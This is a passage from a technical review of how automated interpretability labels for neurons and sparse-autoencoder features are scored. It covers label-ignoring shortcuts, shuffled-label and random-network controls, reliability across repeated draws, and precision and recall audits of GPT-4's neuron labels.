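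The first four rows give balanced accuracy and the last gives a correlation.

### How much the marks can reveal

Chen also gives a limit on how well any rule can do if it reads only the marks:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ · (1 + TV), where TV = ½ · Σ |p₊(s) − p₋(s)|.

Here s is the information about the marks that the rule uses, such as their number, and p₊(s) and p₋(s) are the shares of activating and non-activating texts with the value s. The sum runs over all values of s. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if every value is equally common in the two groups and 1 if the groups have no value in common.

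In the design that EleutherAI described in 2024, each wrongly marked text gets as many random marks as the average text has. Suppose the correctly marked texts have one, two or three marks equally often, so every wrongly marked text gets two. Then

TV = ½ · (|⅓ − 0| + |⅓ − 1| + |⅓ − 0|) = ⅔,

and the limit is ½ · (1 + ⅔) = 0.83. The rule "answer yes unless there are exactly two marks" reaches it, because it accepts two-thirds of the correctly marked texts and rejects all the others. Matching the average number of marks is therefore not enough. The software has to match how often each number occurs, and the same is true of positions.

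### Splitting a simulation score in two

A simulator can raise its score by finding the right passages or by finding the right tokens within them. The score splits exactly into these two parts:

r = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂.

The first term is the within-passage part, in which r_w is the correlation between the real and predicted activations after subtracting each passage's average from its tokens in both sets. The second term is the between-passage part, in which r_b is the correlation between the real and predicted passage averages, weighted by passage length. The quantity η² is the share of the variation in the real activations that comes from differences between passage averages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions.

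In an example with two passages, "please don't stop now" and "we ate lunch outside", each word counts as one token. The feature's activation is 1 on "stop" and 0 on the other seven words, so η² = 1/7. Three sets of predictions would score as follows.

| Prediction | Within | Between | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on "stop", 0 elsewhere | 0.86 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| 1 on "stop", 0.5 on the rest of its passage, 0 elsewhere | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
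| 1 on the whole first passage, 0 elsewhere | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

A vague label such as "encouragement" could produce the last prediction, which scores 0.38 without any information about which word matters. In general, a prediction that is constant within each passage can't score above η. On OpenAI's 400 neurons, η averaged 0.288, so someone who knew only each passage's true average activation could have scored higher than GPT-4's 0.160.

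The split also changes how to interpret a comparison between simulators. Jev, the commercial model that Chen tested on the same neurons, scored 0.197. It led GPT-4 by 0.037, and 0.027 of that lead came from the between-passage part, so Jev's advantage was mostly in telling which passages were active. When Chen ranked the tokens by activation instead of using the activations, Jev had no detectable lead.

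A simulator that sees one passage at a time needs the label to tell which passages fit it, so a large between-passage part can come from proper use of the label. Jev's score fell to 0.017 when Chen gave it labels from other neurons. But a label that scores well this way may describe only the subject of the text, so the within-passage part is more useful to someone who wants to know which tokens activate the unit.

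### Whether the shortcuts distorted the scores

Language models may not use a shortcut even when one exists. To test this, Chen examined three scorers' answers for 50 features, focusing on the fuzzing items where the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer. There were only 16 such items per scorer. Eleven were activating texts whose middle token was unmarked, and the scorers correctly accepted 9, 9 and 10 of them. The other five were non-activating texts whose middle token was marked, and all three scorers correctly rejected every one.

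The scorers therefore agreed with the rule on at most two of 16 items, and those may have been ordinary mistakes, since the scorers also rejected 21% to 31% of the activating texts with a marked middle token. This is decent evidence against heavy use of the middle-token shortcut, but with only 16 items, the true rate could still be as high as 38%. The evidence on mark counts is less reassuring, because the scorers did somewhat better on features where the mark-count rule did better (rank correlations of about 0.3). The scorers may have been using the count, or both they and the rule may do well on features that fire on few tokens.

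A shortcut could also change which features score highest. Chen tested this on 49 features by comparing Jev's simulation scores on Neuronpedia's stored examples with its scores on 64-token windows cut from web text, with the peak at a random position. Chen decided in advance to count the shortcut as harmful if the stored-example scores correlated more strongly with the middle-token rule's scores than with the new-window scores. The rank correlations were 0.51 with the rule and 0.73 with the new windows, so the test did not show that the shortcut had reordered the features.

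The test could have missed a moderate effect, however. When Chen ran it on artificial rankings that mixed the two influences, it detected harm only when the cropping had a weight of at least about 0.6. The correlation between the two sets of scores was also lower than the roughly 0.9 that noise alone would have allowed, so something else probably moved some features up or down. The cause could have been the shortcut, the length of the windows or the different mix of texts. Even if the shortcut is harmless, published rankings may be wrong for another reason, since van der Ben and colleagues found that just drawing new examples can change their order.

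Jev's average score fell from 0.478 on the stored examples to 0.331 on the new windows, and scores fell for 44 of the 49 features. Scores from centred examples are therefore not comparable with scores from ordinary text, although the change in length and mix may explain part of the gap.

The choice between labels is harder to assess. Chen scored all 105 labels that Neuronpedia stores for these features, and the same label scored highest on both sets for 36 of the 49 features. But the best label differed between two halves of one set about as often as it did between the two sets, so ten windows per feature are too few to tell whether the choice of set affects which label scores best.

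Shortcuts seem more dangerous when a scorer is trained on data that contain them. Chen trained a small model to predict which tokens fire in Neuronpedia's stored examples, and it scored 0.526 on features left out of its training. A copy trained without any labels still scored 0.438, or 83% as much. On the new windows, the first model dropped to 0.193, a 63% loss, while Jev lost 31%. The first model did use its labels to some extent, because it kept only 12% of its score when Chen left them blank, well below the 50% threshold Chen had set in advance for calling it a shortcut user. But a model trained only with labels may fail on blank ones simply because its training didn't include any, so the copy trained without labels is the better comparison. Anyone who fine-tunes a simulator should train such a copy too.

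### Shuffled labels

The most direct way to check whether a scorer uses the label is to replace it with a label from another unit, keeping the test texts, prompt and scorer fixed. If the score hardly changes, it didn't depend on the label. EleutherAI included a random-label baseline of this kind in 2024.

On the new windows, Jev scored 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and the right label did better for 46 of the 49 features. Most of the 0.331 (0.285) was within passages. The best single position for all features, which Chen picked after seeing the results, scored 0.015. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, scored 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The control can also show that a scorer is useless. Two open models of the same type as Jev scored about zero on OpenAI's neurons and did no better with the right labels than with shuffled ones.

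Jev chooses between answer options that each have a name and a definition, and it evidently answers partly from the names, which could have affected these scores. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) swapped the definitions of "yes" and "no" and found that Jev switched to the other definition in 32.5% of cases, compared with 2.1% when the names were 0 and 1. The names' influence can't explain the gap between right and shuffled labels, because Chen used the same options for both, but it is a reason not to trust Jev's scores with a new set of options until somebody has tested them.

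For a single unit, one shuffled label is not enough, since it might do badly by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a formula for comparing a result with random controls, and it works here too:

p = (1 + number of shuffled labels that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1),

where B is the number of shuffled labels tried. A small p means that a randomly chosen label would rarely do as well. If the real label beats all 19 shuffled ones, p = 1/20 = 0.05. With one shuffled label, p can't fall below 0.5.

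A low p still doesn't show that the label is specific to its unit. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, labelled SAE features of OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into the movements of a robot arm. An explainer model wrote labels from video clips, and a second model used each label to predict how active the feature was in new clips. Over 12 combinations of feature and task, the predictions had an average AUROC of 0.76. When the second model used another feature's label, the average on the same clips was 0.58.

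One feature's label, about placing a book in the back compartment of a desk caddy and letting go, scored 0.97, but a shuffled label scored 0.92 on the same clips. Rogers and colleagues explain that other features on the same task have labels about similar movements, so the label is accurate but not specific. With about two dozen clips per combination, each score is uncertain by roughly 0.2 either way, so the gap of 0.05 could be noise. A random label from an unrelated task would probably have scored much lower and hidden the problem.

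The difference between the real and the shuffled score can also mislead. A label about the empty arm swinging into the workspace scored 0.53, barely above chance, but its shuffled control scored about 0.07, so the difference was 0.46. Another label, about an open gripper approaching a coffee pot, scored 0.42, while its shuffled control scored about 0.95. A table should list both scores, not only the difference. Rogers and colleagues conclude that their method works on average but treat each label as a hypothesis, which seems right.

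Shuffling also misses labels that are wrong in a detail. The label "the word stop" would easily outscore labels about tax law or football on the texts that activate the "don't stop" feature. Zhang and Wang tested a subtler mistake on 80 artificial features, each with a strong, a weak and a zero level of activation. For every feature they wrote a correct label and a false one that reversed the strong and weak levels, as if a feature that fires more on hurricanes than on rain were labelled as firing more on rain. The correct label scored higher for at most 22 of the 80 features in the yes-or-no tests, for 67 in a test where the scorer predicts activation on a numerical scale, and for all 80 in Zhang and Wang's own test, where the scorer ranks three texts by activation.

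The experiment favours tests that measure how strongly the feature fires, since both labels give the same answers about whether it fires. But it shows that a false label can pass a shuffled-label control, because the control only rules out labels unrelated to the unit. A stricter control would use three kinds of wrong label: one from a random unit, one from a unit that fires on similar texts, and a copy of the real label with one detail changed. If the altered copy scores as well as the real label, the test can't support that detail.

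### Repairing the test

Cutting windows at random offsets removes the position shortcut. For each of the 49 features, Chen took five places in ordinary web text where the feature fired and cut a 64-token window around each, with the peak equally likely to fall at any position in the window. Chen then added five random windows per feature. On these windows, predicting activity on the middle token scored 0.003.

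Chen first tried joining four stored examples into one longer passage, but this only moved the peaks to the middle of each piece. A rule that marked those four positions scored 0.496, slightly more than Jev. Another easy mistake is to leave out the start-of-text marker when computing new activations. The first real token then gets an abnormally large internal value, which activates many SAE features. On the stored examples, the median correlation between Chen's activations and Neuronpedia's was 0.082 without the marker and 0.978 with it.

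For fuzzing, Chen proposes giving each non-activating text the marks of a randomly chosen activating text for the same feature, using windows of the same length. The marks then have the same distribution in both groups, so TV is 0 and no rule that uses only the marks can be expected to beat 0.5. Chen has derived this fix but not built it, and it wouldn't remove every shortcut. If one prompt contains several texts, the marked words in the activating texts may resemble each other while those in the other texts look random. A scorer could then pick out the activating texts without the label, and only a shuffled-label control would reveal this.

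Random offsets don't help with the third shortcut, because any test that mixes strongly activating passages with random ones has large differences between passages. Shuffling the order in the files stops a rule from using it, but a simulator can still score well by finding the right passages. Reporting the within-passage part of the score next to the total addresses this.

Chen recommends publishing, next to every score, the score of the best rule that ignores the label. Chen also recommends counting a score as evidence about the label only if it beats that rule and shuffling the labels lowers it to the rule's level or below. Requiring a score to beat the rule is arguably too strict, because Jev scored below the middle-token rule on the stored examples, yet its results on the new windows show that it does use labels. Still, if a rule that ignores the label scores 0.979, nobody should take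 a score of 0.84, or even 0.95, as a sign of a good label.

The researcher should choose the rules before seeing the scores, because the best of many rules will beat chance by luck. A short list would cover each token position, each mark position, the number of marks and the order of the passages. A rule discovered later still belongs in the table, with a note that it came later.

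## Running controls with known answers, random networks and repeated draws

Shuffling labels tests whether a score depends on the label, but not whether the pipeline finds the right label. A researcher can test that by running the whole pipeline on units whose right label is already known. Running it on an untrained network and repeating it with new examples also helps.

### Units with a known label

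The simplest unit with a known answer is a short program, such as one that returns 1 on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" and 0 on every other token. The researcher runs it over the usual text and passes its output to the explainer as if it came from a real feature. If the explainer returns the label "the word stop", the label is certainly wrong, because the program returns 0 on "stop" in any other context.

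OpenAI's 2023 project included invented neurons of this kind, called neuron puzzles, for which the team wrote the correct explanation and some plausible false ones. In the same year, Schwettmann and colleagues released FIND, a benchmark of functions with known descriptions. They found that a language-model agent with the ability to query a function often worked out its general behaviour but tended to miss local details. The label "the word stop" is a similar mistake because it captures the general pattern but misses the condition. Those tests used models that are now old, but the 2026 tests of HyVE apply the same idea to newer agents, using circuits that people had built from programs.

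Unlike a real feature, a program never fires on a stray token, so a pipeline that fails on programs will probably do worse on features. But succeeding on programs doesn't guarantee that it will work on features.

### Scores that fall when the label is wrong

Known answers can also test the scoring formula. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats every score as a comparison of two lists, one of the unit's activation on each input and one of whether each input fits the label. In the paper's example, a neuron fires on pictures of pets, and the test has two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" gets perfect recall and "dog" gets perfect precision, so neither measure alone singles out "pet". Intersection over union (IoU) does, by dividing the number of inputs that both fit the label and activate the unit by the number that do at least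 one.

This example led to two tests for scoring formulas. The missing-labels test takes the correct list for a concept and deletes half of its positive entries at random, which simulates too narrow a label. The extra-labels test adds false positives to the list, which simulates too broad a label. A usable formula should give a clearly lower score in both cases.

Some arithmetic shows why many formulas fail. Suppose a unit fires on 100 of 100,000 texts.

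| Label covers | Balanced accuracy | IoU | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly the 100 activating texts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| those 100 and 100 others | 0.9995 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| only 50 of the activating texts | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Half of the examples the over-broad label covers are false positives, but its balanced accuracy drops by only 0.0005. The section on sorting examples describes this weakness on rare units, which AUROC shares.

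Oikarinen and colleagues tried 18 formulas on vision and language models, and five passed both tests: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. AUROC failed, as did recall on its own. Correlation also failed when they computed it on top-and-random samples, OpenAI's usual design. A researcher who has already run a detection test can estimate precision and F1 for ordinary text without rerunning it, using the acceptance rates t and f and the unit's firing rate p.

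Deleting entries at random only roughly imitates a real mistake. A narrow label usually misses a coherent group, such as every instance of "won't stop", and if that group has weak activations, the correlation will fall by less than in the table. Oikarinen and colleagues present the tests as a minimum requirement, which seems about right.

### Whether the autoencoder finds known features

A label for an SAE feature can be accurate even if the feature is an artefact of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with synthetic activations. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE with matching settings (3,200 features, 20 of which could be active at a time) and checked how many of the original directions the SAEs found.

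When all directions were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example, came close to only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some directions were far more common than others, all four explained about 71% of the variation. TopK found 43% of the directions and the other three found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

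This test is unrealistic in two ways. The invented features occur independently, which makes them easier to find than features with realistic correlations would be, Korznikov and colleagues argue. But the space is more crowded, which makes them harder to find: the test has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, while their experiments on Gemma-2 2B had 160 in 2,304. The recovery rates therefore shouldn't be applied to real SAEs. Still, no score that compares a label with an SAE feature's activations could reveal this failure, because such a score doesn't test whether the SAE found a real feature.

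### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the usual pipeline on networks with random weights. They trained SAEs on several versions of each of five Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The versions differ partly in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input.

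| Version | What is random | Fuzzing scores on Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | nothing | high |
| Re-randomised, with embeddings | all weights, with the mean and variance of the trained ones | overlap with trained |
| Re-randomised, without embeddings | all weights except those that convert tokens to numbers and back | overlap with trained |
| Step 0 | the model's own weights before training | overlap with trained |
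| Noise control | a trained model that gets a fresh random embedding each time a token occurs | near chance |

Llama-3.1-70B labelled 100 sampled features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing, measured by AUROC. On the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped in every layer examined. On the smallest, the randomised versions scored relatively low. This fits an earlier result from Anthropic, where label scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. The outcome therefore depends on the model, so researchers have to run the control on the model they are studying. The control took about one GPU-hour per version for Pythia-160M and about 70 for Pythia-6.9B.

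The averages also barely depended on the quality of the SAE. Heap and colleagues deliberately trained poor SAEs on Pythia-1B, with few features and only four active at a time. These SAEs reconstructed the activations much less accurately than the standard ones, but their labels scored about as well.

### What a high score on a random network means

This result could mean that the score is uninformative, since a network that has learned nothing scores as well as a trained one. It could also mean that the score is correct, because the activations of a random network still carry information about the text. The word "papers" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, and the random layers turn that list into something similar each time. An SAE can find this pattern, and a language model can describe it.

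Heap and colleagues give the algebra for a single layer. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a long list with few non-zero entries and each column of D is the direction of one entry. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions change from D to WD, but z stays the same, so an SAE can still look for it. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. In experiments with small random networks, these steps seemed to preserve the sparse structure and possibly strengthened it. Heap and colleagues did not determine which effect matters more in full-sized models.

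The noise control supports the second reading. It breaks the link between a token and its embedding, and the scores fall to about chance, so the pipeline doesn't give high scores to every label it produces. But a correct score can still be poor evidence that the model learned a concept. "The word papers" may be a true label for a feature of an untrained network, but that feature can't be a result of training. Anyone who cites high average scores as a sign that an SAE has found learned concepts should show that the scores are higher than those from a randomised copy of the model.

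Heap and colleagues also propose a measure that does separate the versions. They calculate the share p of a feature's total activation on each distinct token in its strongest examples, then take the entropy, H = −Σ p log p. This is 0 for a feature that fires on a single token and grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but generally stayed low in randomised ones. The noise control also had high entropy, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of an abstract feature. Only the trained model had features that combined high entropy with high label scores.

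The examples printed for the randomised versions of Pythia-6.9B can be used as neuron puzzles, though they weren't designed for that. Each of nine features fires on the same word or word fragment, such as "trainers", "Stark" or "Christian", in all three of its strongest examples. Only two of the nine labels name that word as the pattern. The label for the "Stark" feature describes people or entities with authority over something. The explainer may have seen weaker examples with other words, but these features look very easy to label, and most of the labels are vague or wrong.

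High scores don't rule out such mistakes. One feature of the trained model fires on "Kre" in names such as "Kreiger" and "Kregen". Its label, which scored 0.961, describes words starting with "Re" that often indicate repetition or return. Fuzzing only requires the label to fit marks on "Kre" better than marks on random words, and it presumably does.

### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the subject model trained and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In the formulas from the first section, the encoder W_enc determines when each feature fires, and the decoder W_dec contains the features' directions. They trained three restricted versions:

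- The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions throughout training.
- The soft-frozen decoder can move, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)
- The frozen encoder keeps its random starting weights, so training can change only the thresholds for firing and the decoder.

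Korznikov and colleagues compared labels for a fully trained SAE and a soft-frozen one on Gemma-2 2B, using 200 features from each. GPT-4o-mini wrote each label from up to 15 strong examples and then judged 50 activating and 50 random texts. In a single run, average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one (the abstract gives 0.87). They conclude that such scores are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

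The soft-frozen result is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A label describes when a feature fires, which depends on the encoder, and the encoder was free to learn. The decoder was also less random than "frozen" suggests. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a perpendicular target, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is far above chance and the decoder could still learn a lot.

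The frozen encoder is the better control for labels because it holds fixed most of what determines when a feature fires. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, so the label score distinguishes it from the trained SAE. Some random directions still scored well, so a handful of convincing features are not proof that the SAE learned something. A researcher choosing from tens of thousands of features can find convincing ones in almost any SAE.

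### Repeating the measurement

Even a score that passes these controls may be unreliable (see the first section). Van der Ben and colleagues varied one step of the pipeline at a time for SAE features of Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, aiming for about 250 features each time. They used four text collections, five random draws of examples, two explainers, and three paraphrases of each label, and did all the scoring with Gemini Flash.

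Their main statistic is the intraclass correlation from the first section,

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within),

where the two variances are those between features and within one feature's repeated scores. They call values of 0.75 or more good and values below 0.5 poor. An estimate can be slightly negative if one feature's scores differ from each other more than chance would predict. The table gives Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

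| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Detection is the steadiest score overall, but its ICC is still poor when the examples change, partly because features differ so little in their detection scores. Within a draw, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.05, which is also how much one changed answer moves a score based on ten activating and ten non-activating texts. A feature's detection score therefore changes little between draws, but researchers can't use it to tell which of two features has the better label.

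The second statistic is top-k overlap, which shows whether the same features come out best each time. If A and B are the k best features in two runs, the overlap is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

and for random choices from N features it would be about k/(2N − k). Van der Ben and colleagues report the ratio of the two, called lift. Lift is easier to judge when converted back into a number of features. On Pythia-160M, two paraphrases shared about nine of their ten best features by detection score and seven by simulation score. Two draws shared fewer than one on average by either score.

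Each new draw changed both the label and the texts used to test it, so the low values could come from either. The results for one feature suggest that the test texts matter more. All five draws produced nearly the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. The detection score was 0.65 every time.

The simulation scores also depended on something other than the features. On Pythia-160M, the five draws averaged 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12, so the stable averages that van der Ben and colleagues describe don't extend to simulation across draws. Apertus-8B had similar averages in the same order, although its features are entirely different. A likely cause is that each draw picked examples from the same places in every feature's ranking.

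Such a shared shift lowers the ICC but doesn't affect comparisons between features within one draw. Removing the shift, using the published averages and standard deviations, raises the ICC for simulation to only about 0.12 on Pythia-160M and 0.04 on Apertus-8B. The overlap of the best features also suggests that the shift doesn't explain the instability, since a shift that affects all features equally can't change their order. The instability is therefore real in these data, but it may be worse than in other setups for two reasons.

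First, with the simulation prompt that van der Ben and colleagues print, the model predicts one number per text, not one per token as in OpenAI's method. A correlation computed from ten texts has a standard deviation of about 0.33 by chance alone, and the scores within each draw had standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.35. A test on hundreds of tokens might be steadier. Second, their fuzzing scores averaged between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above chance, while the medians in Paulo and colleagues' tests were around 0.75. Scores near chance for almost every feature can't rank the features consistently, so the finding that fuzzing is unreliable may apply mainly to this version of it.

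Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much each choice contributes to variation in scores. In their main text, the draw accounts for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M, but their detailed table gives 50%, with a 95% interval of 46% to 54%. The draw is the largest source in both, while the type of SAE contributes 2% in the table. The table's shares add up to about 100% without including differences between features, so we can use them to compare the sources with each other but not to determine how much of a score reflects the feature.

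The shared shift is the more practical concern when comparing SAEs. On Pythia-160M, the largest difference in average simulation score between two SAE types was 0.15, while two draws for the same SAE differed by as much as 0.65. Comparisons between two SAEs should therefore use the same set of draws and report the difference for each draw.

### When two text collections disagree

A feature that gets different scores on different kinds of text may simply behave differently on them. One Pythia-160M feature got a label about bacterial species and infection from general web text and a label about computer viruses from source code. Its simulation scores were 0.87 and 0.79. Both labels may be accurate for the text they came from, and the feature may respond to a broad idea of infection. (The section on new inputs returns to labels that hold in one setting and fail in another.)

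But real differences can't explain all the disagreement. The Pile and C4 are both collections of general text, yet their lists of the ten best features by simulation score overlapped no more than chance would predict. Comparing collections also means drawing new examples, which adds noise. Researchers can separate this noise from real differences by making several draws from each collection. If a feature's scores differ more between collections than within them, the difference is probably real, and researchers should include the kind of text in the label.

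### How many draws to run and what to report

Van der Ben and colleagues used five draws but don't recommend a number. A standard formula from psychological testing, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives one. To raise the reliability of an average score from ICC to a target R, the researcher needs

m = R(1 − ICC) / [ICC(1 − R)]

draws. For detection with a target of 0.75, this comes to 14 draws on Pythia-160M and 40 on Apertus-8B. A target of 0.5 takes 5 and 14. If the ICC is about zero, as for simulation, averaging more draws won't help and the test itself has to change. These numbers are for draws of ten activating texts, and a larger test set should need fewer.

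Five draws on a hundred or more features are a reasonable start, since they give a rough ICC from which to calculate the final number of draws. The draws are worth running in two ways. Changing the test texts while keeping the labels fixed shows how noisy the test is, and changing the explainer's examples while keeping the test texts fixed shows how much the labels vary. Only the first is needed for a published label.

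Five draws may be far too few for a single label. For the algebra feature, the five simulation scores average 0.26, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.71. A researcher who plans to rely on one label should keep adding draws until the interval is narrow enough for the decision at hand.

Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that a score passes if its ICC is at least 0.5 and the lift for its best features is at least 2. The second threshold is too lenient. With 239 features, two lists of ten reach a lift of 2 when they share an average of 0.8 features, so a score could pass this check even if its top ten features were almost entirely different each time.

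Besides the fields in van der Ben and colleagues' checklist, a report should contain:

- the scorer's name and version, and the number of activating and non-activating texts in each draw;
- the average score for every draw, so that readers can see a shared shift;
- the ICC with its 95% interval, and whether shared shifts count as error;
- the average number of features that two draws' top-k lists have in common, next to the number expected by chance, k²/N;
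- the average and interval across draws for any label that the report discusses individually;
- the scores from the same pipeline on a randomised copy of the subject model and on a noise control, if the report makes claims about what the model has learned;
- the number of known units in the test, the share that got a correct label, and the wrong labels in full.

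## Testing what the label predicts on new inputs and under intervention

Averaging over more draws makes a score steadier, but it doesn't help if the text collection rarely contains inputs that would refute the label. A researcher can get such inputs by having a language model write sentences that fit the label, then running the subject model on them and counting how many make the unit fire. If the "don't stop" feature is labeled "the word stop", the sentences would probably include "stop the car", which doesn't activate the feature.

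This count estimates the label's precision. To estimate recall, the researcher has to start from texts on which the unit fires.

### An audit of the highest-scoring labels

Huang and colleagues ran both tests in 2023 on labels that GPT-4 had written for GPT-2 XL's neurons. They drew 300 labels at random from the about 1,700 with a simulation score of at least 0.8.

For precision, they prompted GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that the label describes and to put each one in a sentence. For recall, they searched a large corpus for tokens on which the neuron fired and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether the label covered them. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones. GPT-3.5 is unreliable on spelling because it doesn't process text as individual letters, so they used a short program to judge the labels about spelling.

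On average, the neurons failed to fire on about a third of the inputs their labels named (precision 0.64), and the labels missed about half of the inputs on which the neurons fired (recall 0.50). The average F1 was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for labels paired with random neurons, so the labels did contain information about their neurons. But these were the best 0.6% of all the labels, and most users would expect them to be more accurate.

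A label might still describe several neurons together better than it describes one. To test this, Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect the label's concept from the activations of several neurons with similar labels. F1 rose to 0.73 with 16 of these neurons, but it reached 0.69 with 16 random neurons from one layer. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the classifier, not the labels.

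Within the sample, labels with higher simulation scores did not have higher F1 (correlation −0.1, 95% interval roughly −0.21 to 0.01). All 300 labels had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. But if the two measures correlated at 0.5 over all neurons, and scores varied a quarter as much in the sample as they do overall, the usual formula for a restricted range would predict a correlation of about 0.14 in the sample. This is still above the interval, so the narrow range may not be the whole explanation.

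The audit included no low-scoring labels, so it can't show whether a label scoring 0.9 is better than one scoring 0.2. But it gives no reason to prefer a label scoring 0.95 to one scoring 0.82.

### Why five random texts miss the counterexample

OpenAI's test, which uses five top passages and five random ones, rarely penalises an over-broad label. Huang and colleagues calculated how often it would do so for a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001". The label's precision is 0.5 because the neuron fires on only one of the two years named.

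If the simulator follows the label perfectly, the score drops only when one of the random passages contains "2001". If q is the share of texts in the corpus that contain "2001", the chance of this is

1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q.

If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that the test includes a counterexample is 0.5%, and the faulty label gets a perfect score the other 99.5% of the time. A researcher would need about 3,000 random texts to have a 95% chance of including at least one counterexample. When the test starts from the label, about half of the sentences contain "2001", and the neuron fires on none of those.

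### Errors in both directions

Some labels failed both tests, apparently for the same reason. A neuron labelled "days of the week" also fired on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on". The day names that didn't activate it had no "on" before them. The neuron seems to respond partly to the preposition, which the label doesn't mention.

Other neurons fired on the opposite of what their labels named. One neuron, labeled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", fired about as strongly when Huang and colleagues replaced "negligible impact" with "drastic impact" and made similar changes in other sentences. It may respond to the size of a change, whether large or small. They found at least six cases of this kind among 100 labels that had missed some activations. In most of the others, the neuron also fired on a second group of inputs that shared a theme unrelated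 to the label.

Vague labels are hard to test. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". Whoever writes the test sentences has to decide whether this covers pasta, and the label's precision depends on that decision. Similarly, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks. Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences, so their figures measure each label only on the clearer cases.

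### Limits of tests that start from the label

A language model asked to list 20 examples will probably choose typical ones. For "animals", it may list dogs and cats but no sea urchins, and a label that holds only for familiar animals would then score too high. The prompt should therefore specify unusual examples and varied contexts as well.

The test result also depends on the threshold for firing. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, although OpenAI had described a score of 0.8 only as a sign that the label accounts for most of the neuron's strongest activity. Weak activations on unrelated text lower recall even if the label describes every strong one. Someone who plans to use only strong activations should repeat the test with a higher threshold.

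A failed prediction is harder to interpret for an SAE feature than for a neuron. Tian and colleagues point out that a neuron is part of the model, so if it doesn't fire on inputs that the label names, the label is wrong. An SAE feature is only a learned approximation of something in the model. When it stays inactive, the label may be wrong, or the SAE may have failed to detect a concept that the label describes correctly. The feature is a poor detector in either case, but the difference matters when comparing explainers, and testing several labels for the same feature helps.

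Some versions of the test are very lenient. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. They took the highest activation in each sentence, and the label passed if the average of these was higher for the first five. An SAE feature is usually inactive, so one activating sentence out of five can be enough. For example, if a feature fires only on "don't stop", the label "the word stop" would pass if one of its five sentences contained that phrase. A neuron's two averages hardly ever tie, so even an unrelated label would pass about half the time. *SAEExplainer* (2026) still uses this test. Reporting precision and recall separately, as Huang and colleagues did, takes little extra work and is much more informative.

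### Swapping activations between prompts

A unit can respond to years without the model using it when it has to work out a date. Huang and colleagues tested for use with an interchange intervention, which copies a unit's activation from one run of the model into another. They illustrate it with a neuron labelled "years":

1. The model reads "The year after 2023 is" and outputs 2024.
2. It reads "The year after 2000 is" and outputs 2001. The researcher records the neuron's activation.
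3. The model reads the 2023 prompt again, but this time the researcher replaces the neuron's activation with the recorded one.

If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the output should change to 2001. If the output stays at 2024, the neuron doesn't carry that information, at least not on its own. The score is the share of prompt pairs for which the output changes as predicted.

For their experiments, Huang and colleagues chose six concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, that cover 27% of the labels, and designed two tasks for each. In one task GPT-2 XL converts miles to kilometres, and in another it names a country's capital. Each task had 256 pairs of prompts, and the model answered all the unmodified prompts correctly.

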